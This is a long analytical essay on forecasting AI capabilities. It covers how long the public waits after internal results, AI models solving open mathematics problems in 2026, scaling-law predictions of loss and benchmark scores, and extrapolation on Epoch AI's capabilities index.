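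InstructGPT, released in January 2022, removed much of this work. OpenAI trained it on human judgements of its answers, so users could simply state a request. Early that year, OpenAI also finished training the first GPT-3.5 models on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Outside developers could build on these models for most of 2022, but OpenAI did not publicly announce an update called GPT-3.5 until it released ChatGPT, as AIwire (2022) pointed out.

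In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), four people who worked on ChatGPT explain how little of it was technically new. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between the models.

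Liam Fedus, another of the developers, said the team had added conversations to the training data and adjusted the training process, and that the conversations had made a large difference. ChatGPT could ask what a vague request meant, and a user could correct it and try again. It was also free during what OpenAI called a research preview, and ran in an ordinary web page.

The developers had a motive to play down the technical advance, since they didn't want to oversell an experimental product. Schulman also gave no scores. But the earlier models were available for any developer to compare with ChatGPT, which supports this account. ChatGPT was therefore not a capability jump by the usual benchmarks, though it may have been one in conversation, which those benchmarks hardly measured.

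Use of ChatGPT clearly jumped after its release. Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quotes. It reached a million users in five days and, according to Thompson, 100 million within two months.

Someone who had used the GPT-3.5 models in the summer of 2022 could have predicted most of what ChatGPT would be able to do, but even its makers could not predict its popularity. They had some reason for caution, since Fedus knew of many failed attempts at a general-purpose chatbot, and Schulman recalled that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested this one liked it but did not rave about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he had expected another company to build a chat product on these models first.

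### GPT-4

Schulman gave another reason for the lack of excitement inside OpenAI when Manke interviewed him for the University of California. The company had already trained GPT-4, a much stronger model, before it released ChatGPT. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, TwinMind's machine-generated summary of a different interview with Schulman, dates the end of that training to August 2022. OpenAI's staff were therefore comparing ChatGPT with a better model, when most of the public had never used a language model at all.

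OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about three and a half months after ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, far better than GPT-3.5. The model behind ChatGPT had existed for about nine months or more before its public release, and GPT-4 for about seven. The public therefore saw roughly six months of progress in three and a half months, which made progress look faster than it was.

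GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 fit the longer trend, as did GPT-5's gain over GPT-4. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Nearly three years passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but people who had not followed the models in between saw all of that progress in one winter.

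The one public hint of GPT-4 before its release was Bing Chat, a search chatbot that Microsoft introduced in early 2023. OpenAI said only that it ran on one of its "next-generation models", and Microsoft confirmed in March that this was GPT-4. Some people had therefore used GPT-4 for weeks without knowing it.

### From olympiad problems to open ones

OpenAI told the public almost nothing about GPT-4 before releasing it. In mathematics, companies have more often announced an internal model's results before letting outsiders use the model.

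The recent sequence begins in January 2024, when Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school pupils. That July, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from that year's Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

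A year later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the time limits, so the improvement was greater than one extra problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that mathematicians were shocked, because few had expected models to become so good so soon. OpenAI said that its model came from a separate line of research, that it had no plans to release the model soon, and that the forthcoming GPT-5 would lack the same mathematical ability, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5 to launch soon as OpenAI showcases major AI milestone*.

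Olympiad problems have known answers, so researchers next tried AI on unsolved questions, and many started with those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's public list of Erdős problems recorded 111 as newly solved from January 2024 through August 2025, or between five and six a month, although some of the solutions were years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI mistakenly announced old solutions as new ones, but AI later began to contribute real proofs. By late March 2026, it had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, some with almost no human involvement, according to Dahlgren (2026) in *AI for mathematics*.

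Public models did some of this early work. Epoch AI added a set of open problems to its FrontierMath benchmark in February 2026, and within weeks researchers got Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to solve one of them.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, and a week later human researchers used its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems. Between them, four systems got passing grades on seven, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

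On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reported that other mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for almost six weeks by then.

In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. No one had made progress on the main question behind each result for at least a decade. One result gave new limits on how densely spheres can pack into high-dimensional space, and another disproved a long-standing conjecture about infinite groups. OpenAI released the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

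On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by a still newer internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results, so most were general proofs.

The most famous result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the important zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

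djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the same rate, a full year would bring 64, or 16 times the record.

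This is better evidence of a jump than any company's list of successes, because the ranking doesn't depend on which problems a company attempted or which results it chose to publish. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried a similar approach with lists mathematicians had drawn up earlier, such as Hilbert's problems. It concluded that discovery was probably accelerating but was difficult to measure. Most of the largest results came after that.

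### What the 2025 record foreshadowed

The strongest precursor was the gold-medal result at the July 2025 math olympiad, which showed that general language models could write long proofs. Earlier DeepMind systems had managed this only in a formal language. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei described the result as the latest point in a progression from basic arithmetic to problems that take far longer to think through. Anyone who extended that progression would have expected models to attempt research problems next.

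It was much harder to predict how well the models would do. An olympiad problem has a solution that a talented pupil can find in a few hours with known methods, while an open problem may have no such solution. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt took olympiad gold as a good baseline for the hardest problems models could solve. He thought their mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. The Algorithmic Bridge considers that baseline out of date by May.

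The October results surprised specialists even after the summer's successes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the partial result on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Some of the methods were more familiar. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta-function paper describes its contribution partly as making two existing methods work together. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two of the October problems, which he considered as far apart as problems could be. These methods had already been published, as had those behind AlphaGo, but nobody had known that models would soon combine them so well.

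The 2025 record therefore supported a forecast that AI would solve some open problems in 2026, probably starting with easier ones. It gave little reason to expect AI to solve a third of the most-discussed problems in half a year. Better warnings came in 2026. The unit-distance result came about ten weeks before the August announcement and about five months before the October papers.

### How long the public waits

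The useful quantity for a forecaster is the time between an internal result and public access to a model with similar ability. The table gives the dates for six cases.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Announcement | Public access to similar ability | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Training ended in early 2022 | 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 8 to 11 months |
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
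| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Most frontier models, by early 2026 | About 6 months or less |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | By about 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026, for the mathematics | Early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's October 2026 model | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | None from OpenAI by 6 October | Unknown |

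Six cases are too few to show a trend, although the waits look shorter in 2026 than in 2022. The waits are also measured from different points. Those for the two older models start at the end of training, while Astra's starts when OpenAI announced the mathematics results. Astra had existed for some time before then, so its actual wait was longer than five weeks.

"Similar ability" is also a matter of judgement. The date for the olympiad model relies on Litt's remark that basically every frontier model had by then won gold on the latest olympiad paper. Fable 5 counts as a match for Mythos Preview only outside cybersecurity. Developers had access to most of ChatGPT's underlying ability long before November 2022, so the length of the wait depends on whether they count as the public.

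Safety testing can lengthen the delay if it suggests that a model's capabilities are dangerous. OpenAI slowed Astra's release after finding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety policy, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organisations received the model on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

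Even a short delay before release matters at the current pace. The frontier is rising by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If unreleased models follow the same trend, a 15-week delay puts public models about four points behind internal ones, and a seven-month delay puts them about eight points behind.

An announced internal result is one of the most useful precursors, because the method has already worked at full scale and public release has usually been only months away. In August 2026, for example, an outsider could reasonably have expected to be giving open problems to a model like Astra before the end of the year, and by October this was routine. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes mathematicians giving Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra the statement of an open problem, perhaps with some encouragement, and coming back an hour or two later.

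### What companies choose to show

Companies announce their successes and often keep the number of failures secret. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. At 3%, ten solutions would take about 330 attempts.

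It was also unclear at the time whether Astra was much better than the models already on sale, as thezvi observed in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Fable 5's success with the Jacobian conjecture two weeks earlier suggests that the gap may have been smaller than the announcement implied.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this selection by choosing the problems before testing the AI systems. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each of five AI systems then had $300 per problem to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepted. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. With so few successes, its true rate on problems like these could be from about 0.4% to 10%.

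According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 98% on the hardest published tier of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. It solved two of 68 open problems. That score is consistent with OpenAI's August results, since a model that solves a few per cent of hard problems will solve many if its developer tries enough of them. But anyone judging the model by the August list alone would have expected it to solve far more than two.

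OpenAI disclosed in October that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with published results are about 9% of the total, and full solutions are about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Such rates depend so heavily on which problems are on the list that they can't show a trend unless the list stays the same.

An internal result may also have used resources that customers do not get, though most of the October results seem not to have. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service that anyone can buy, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. But the zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing power. OpenAI published its prompts for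 only ten of the results, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the set-up contributed to the rest.

The absence of an announcement is even harder to interpret. Outside evaluators occasionally get access to internal data, as METR did for a study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but most forecasters have to rely on what companies publish. In the autumn of 2022, the best published OpenAI scores came from GPT-3.5 models, and an outsider could not have inferred from them that GPT-4 was already trained.

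## Predicting a large model from small ones

Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, its researchers predicted the model's final pretraining loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a run of this size is too large for extensive trial and error, so the team needed methods whose results they could predict from small runs.

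Developers usually forecast a large model's test score in two steps. They extrapolate loss from small training runs to the large one, then convert the predicted loss into a score. The extrapolation can be very accurate, but the conversion often isn't.

### From computing power to loss

The first step uses a scaling law, a formula that developers fit to the results of the small runs. OpenAI used this form:

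L(C) = a·C^(−b) + c

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with computing power C.
- C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- a is the removable part of the loss when C = 1.
- b sets how fast the removable part shrinks as C grows.

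Suppose a developer trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or 0.8 times as much. If the loss follows the formula L = aC^(−b) + c, where C is computing power, each further tenfold increase will lower the loss by 0.8 times the previous amount. The three measurements then give a = 1, b ≈ 0.097 and c = 2. For a model trained with 100,000 units, a thousand times as many as the largest of the three, the predicted loss is 100,000^(−0.097) + 2, or about 2.33.

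If the third loss had been 2.65 instead of 2.64, the same calculation would give c = 2.2 and a forecast of 2.39. An error of 0.01 in one small run therefore changes the forecast by 0.06, mainly because it changes the estimate of c.

Real scaling laws have the same weakness. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of c varied so much. Their models were tiny, with 4 million to 34 million parameters for fitting the laws and 268 million for testing them.

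The quality of the fit depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) chosen before training. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings brought the 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination 28% of the time for the small model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Too little tuning makes the smallest models look worse than they are, which distorts the curve used to predict the large model.

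The choice of training runs can also weaken a forecast. Many developers train every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, so model size and data always grow together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that such runs make it hard to separate their effects. The usual error bars may not reveal the problem, since *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) finds that standard confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of computing power used in the fit.

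Careful work can still produce very good forecasts of loss. Before training its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters, the open-model project Marin published a prediction of the model's final loss. The prediction was based on models that took 300 times less computing power, and it was within 0.2% of the actual result, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026).

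However, a scaling law describes one way of training. If the developer finds a better way to train, loss can fall faster than the old law implies, as it did at OpenAI in 2026.

### From loss to test score

The second step needs a curve that relates loss to a score. Developers often use an S-shaped curve, since scores stay near the bottom for weak models, rise, and level off near the ceiling. An invented example for a hard test is:

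score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((L − 2.35)/0.05))

A loss of 2.33 gives a score of 60%, while a loss of 2.39 gives 31%. The error of 0.01 in one small run therefore leads to an error of 29 percentage points in the score. All three small models would also score below 1% on this test, so their scores would be almost useless for predicting where the curve rises.

Marin's small models kept scoring near chance, so it measured the probability they gave to the right answers, which improved smoothly. It then used other developers' models to work out how that probability relates to the score. This assumes the relationship is the same for models with different training.

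OpenAI instead used the small models' rare successes on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions. The researchers gave the small models many attempts at each problem and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as going from 1% to 10%, so small improvements remain visible. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once.

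OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on each group, based on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI reported that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

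This was a real forecast, but of a favourable case. OpenAI published a graph for only one of the six groups, and it left out the problems where a new ability was most likely to appear. It also reported that extrapolation failed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would leave some uncertainty about its abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently on tasks. Lourie and colleagues argue that loss corresponds to ability only among models with the same pretraining data. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

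Post-training makes prediction harder still. For example, no one could have predicted from the pretraining loss of DeepSeek's V3 how far reinforcement learning would raise the model's AIME score.

### Why some tests are harder to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests were hard to predict, even though the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued in 2023 that scoring rules explain many sudden jumps, later joined a larger group to find out why. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

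"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the score on the question falls from 1 to 0 because the wrong answer is now more likely. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well.

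On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability correlated strongly with computing power (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Calculating the probability relative to only the listed options lowered that share to 40%, and converting it into right or wrong marks lowered the share further. The Brier score, which is smoother than right or wrong marks, did not restore the correlation. A smoother score can therefore remove a sudden jump without making performance on individual questions predictable.

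Scores also fluctuate during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 benchmarks and defined a benchmark's noise as the variation in a model's score across the last copies saved during its training. Across the last 30 copies of a model with one billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points, so a forecast that comes closer than this to the final score is probably that close by luck.

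The team then used models with up to about one billion parameters to predict the results of a 13-billion-parameter model. They predicted each benchmark's usual score and its bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts the text of the right answer. The table gives some of the prediction errors as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Error for the usual score | Error for bits per byte |
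|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 38.6% | 5.9% |

If the true GSM8K score were 50%, an error of 38.6% would mean a forecast of about 31% or 69%. The largest errors in the table are on arithmetic and programming, where small models rarely succeed. Bits per byte was easier to predict than the score on 73% of the benchmarks, but much harder on SQuAD. Even a good forecast of bits per byte has to be converted into a score.

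Noisier benchmarks tended to have larger prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.65. Noise therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in error, and a benchmark with low noise can still be hard to predict. Some of the noise is easy to reduce by averaging the scores of several checkpoints saved late in each small model's training, instead of using only the last one. This reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

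Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so no single formula fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones instead of fitting a fixed formula. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws.

### Making an ability appear early

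All these methods work poorly when every small model scores near zero. One solution is to make the task easier for the small models and measure how much help they need.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used weaker models to predict when an ability would appear in stronger ones. They fine-tuned the weaker models, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model began to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that only saw a few examples in its prompt, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more training examples, it appeared at a still higher loss. The researchers fitted a curve to these shifts and extended it back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would begin to succeed.

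The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They made forecasts using copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored near chance, and checked those forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts of the loss at which scores would rise above chance were within 0.1 of the true value.

However, the method gave little advance warning. It worked with models trained on up to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about two times less on the other two benchmarks. An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large difference in score where the curve is steep.

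Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they could not check. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained a larger model on the same data. They also warned that fine-tuning might help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as the work of an agent.

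A newer method gives the small models hints. In one version, described in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) put part of a worked solution in the prompt and varied how much of it the model could see. Scores rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. The researchers could therefore fit one formula relating scores to model size and hint size, then set the hint size to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

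One test used Marin's Delphi models to forecast the largest model's GSM8K score from models with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The largest model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

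The Delphi forecast used a stronger form of help, in which a second model that had the solution influenced each choice of token. It also relied on several training runs at most model sizes. With only one run per size, the average error across all the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. These forecasts are backtests, because the larger models already existed. Only one of the five model families was designed for scaling experiments. Hints also require known solutions, so they could not have been used on the open mathematical problems that models solved in 2026.

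### A warning from inside the model

Some abilities depend on a component that forms earlier in training. If researchers know which component to look for, they can forecast when the ability will appear in the same training run.

Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with induction, the skill of continuing a repeated sequence. After the text "Smith Jones ... Smith", for example, the model predicts "Jones". Two attention heads make this possible. The previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed "Smith" last time, and copies it. The previous-token head forms first. Baherwani and colleagues had found a similar pair in their experiment with lists of numbers.

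Howe trained 30 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on an artificial language. The runs differed only in their random seed. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the time the skill took to appear. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the runs reached both points in the same order.

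A rule that watched for a fall in training loss ranked the runs as well as the internal component did, which makes the correlation alone less impressive. But the component gave earlier warning. The loss rule's median warning was only 50 steps, by which time the skill was already appearing.

Howe then pre-registered the rule, publicly recording its final form before training new models. The rule predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was right in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

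The fixed interval failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the alarm and the skill 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the skill appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, so after an alarm at step 5,000, the skill would be expected at about step 5,950. Howe used this to make a new rule, which predicted that the skill would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. The prediction was correct in all five runs of another blind test.

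False alarms were a more serious problem. Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, none of them set off the alarm. He then designed a language in which the previous-token head was useful for another reason, and all ten models that could not learn induction set it off. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour. In ten models that could learn induction, the combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the skill did.

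The tests are unusually strict, but they cover one simple skill in two-layer models, and Howe kept the pre-registrations in his own public repository instead of with a third party. Public models give some support at a larger scale. A copy of OLMo 2 saved after a billion training tokens already had the previous-token head but lacked the skill. For most abilities that worry developers, such as writing exploits, nobody knows of a comparable component. A frontier developer also can't afford to train dozens of copies of a large model to calibrate an alarm, or to check for false alarms by building versions that lack the ability.

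### Who can make these forecasts

These methods are mostly useful to the developer, who can train small models in the same way as the planned large one, save copies during training, and look inside them. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the forecasts but withheld the model's size, computing power, data and training method, so nobody outside the company could have repeated the forecasts.

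Anyone can test the methods on open model families such as Pythia, OLMo and Delphi, but a scaling law for Delphi does not predict the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train released models and compare it with their scores. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar computing power can perform very differently because of their post-training.

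Developers could share their forecasts without revealing how they train their models. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to record predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs, and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. Marin publicly recorded a prediction of Delphi's loss before the training run. When a developer publishes no forecast, outsiders have to base their own mainly on the scores of models it has already released.

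## Extrapolating the scores of released models

Anyone can plot published scores against release dates and extend the line, but a single benchmark seldom stays useful long enough for this. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A straight line can also rise past the maximum score. If the best score is 20% in one January, 50% in July and 80% the following January, the line predicts 110% by the next July.

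Two measures reduce this problem. The ECI can rely on harder tests as older ones saturate. METR's time horizon rates tasks by how long they take people. It has no fixed maximum, although METR still has to find tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's description of its method. It uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare pupils who sat different papers:

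expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- a is the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point.
- σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), the same kind of S-shaped curve that developers use to convert loss into a score.

The table shows expected scores on two invented tests. Both have a discrimination of 0.2, but test A has a difficulty of 150 and test B 165.

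| Model's ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |
| 180 | 99.8% | 95% |

Ability rises by ten points in every row, but scores on test A rise mostly below an ability of 160, and scores on test B rise mostly above it. Someone who followed only test A would think progress had stopped at 160. A test with higher discrimination would go from very hard to saturated over an even smaller range of ability.

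Models that take both tests make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. The model with an ability of 160 scores 88% on A and 27% on B, and the formula gives those two scores only if B is 15 points harder. Suppose a later model is tested only on B, because A is now too easy, and scores 73%. Its ability must be 170, so it can be compared with older models that took only A. Epoch AI's actual calculation estimates every ability, difficulty and discrimination together from all the available scores.

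Epoch AI arbitrarily fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a rating.

The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Developers can train their models to do well on particular tests and choose which results to report. Epoch AI partly offsets selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. A specialised model may also get a low rating even if it is excellent in its own field.

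*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that equal steps on the index, like equal steps on an IQ scale, are equal only because of the assumptions behind the calculation. It adds that benchmarks depend heavily on the models of their time, so the faster progress since 2024 on both the ECI and the time horizon could reflect a flaw that the two measures share. This is a good reason not to read 14 points a year as a fixed amount of extra intelligence, but it matters less for predicting the next model's score.

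### A forecast tested on a later model

The best check of an extrapolation is to hide the later results, fit a line to the earlier ones and compare the forecast with what happened. Epoch AI publishes a table that makes this possible. The first seven reasoning models to set a record on the index were:

| Model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |
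| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 |

The usual way to fit a line is to minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. For these seven models, that gives:

predicted score = 138.1 + 12.66 × years since 12 September 2024

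Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, 1.74 years after o1-mini, so the line predicts a score of about 160.1. Fable 5 scored 162.5. The trend rises 1.05 points a month, so the 2.4-point difference puts Fable 5 a little over two months ahead.

That is a good result for a forecast eight months ahead, but seven points do not determine a line very precisely. The 90% prediction interval, which includes their scatter and the uncertainty about the slope, runs from about 156 to 164. Fable 5 fell inside it, but a model five months behind the line would have fallen only just outside.

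Five other models set records between GPT-5 Pro and Fable 5. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly on the line, and the other four scored above it, with GPT-5.5 Pro the furthest ahead at about three months. The forecast was slightly too low for most of the period, which fits the faster rate of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates from all 13 record-setting reasoning models.

Fable 5 is only half a month ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, largely because the line is fitted to data that include Fable 5 and the five records just before it. Including a model in the fit pulls the line towards that model's score, so a fit that leaves the model out is better for judging how surprising its release was.

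This exercise is still easier than a real forecast. The scores come from September 2026, after Epoch AI had recalculated the index with newer models and tests, so someone working in October 2025 would have had slightly different numbers. Starting the line at o1-mini also uses hindsight, because Epoch AI published its evidence that reasoning models follow a separate trend only in April 2026. Reasonable alternatives give noticeably different answers:

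| Models used for the line | Rise per year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven reasoning models | 12.7 points | 160.1 | 2.2 months |
| The same, without o1-mini | 10.2 points | 157.7 | 5.6 months |
| The same, without GPT-5 Pro | 14.0 points | 162.0 | 0.4 months |
| All 12 record-setters from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro | 12.4 points | 158.5 | 3.8 months |

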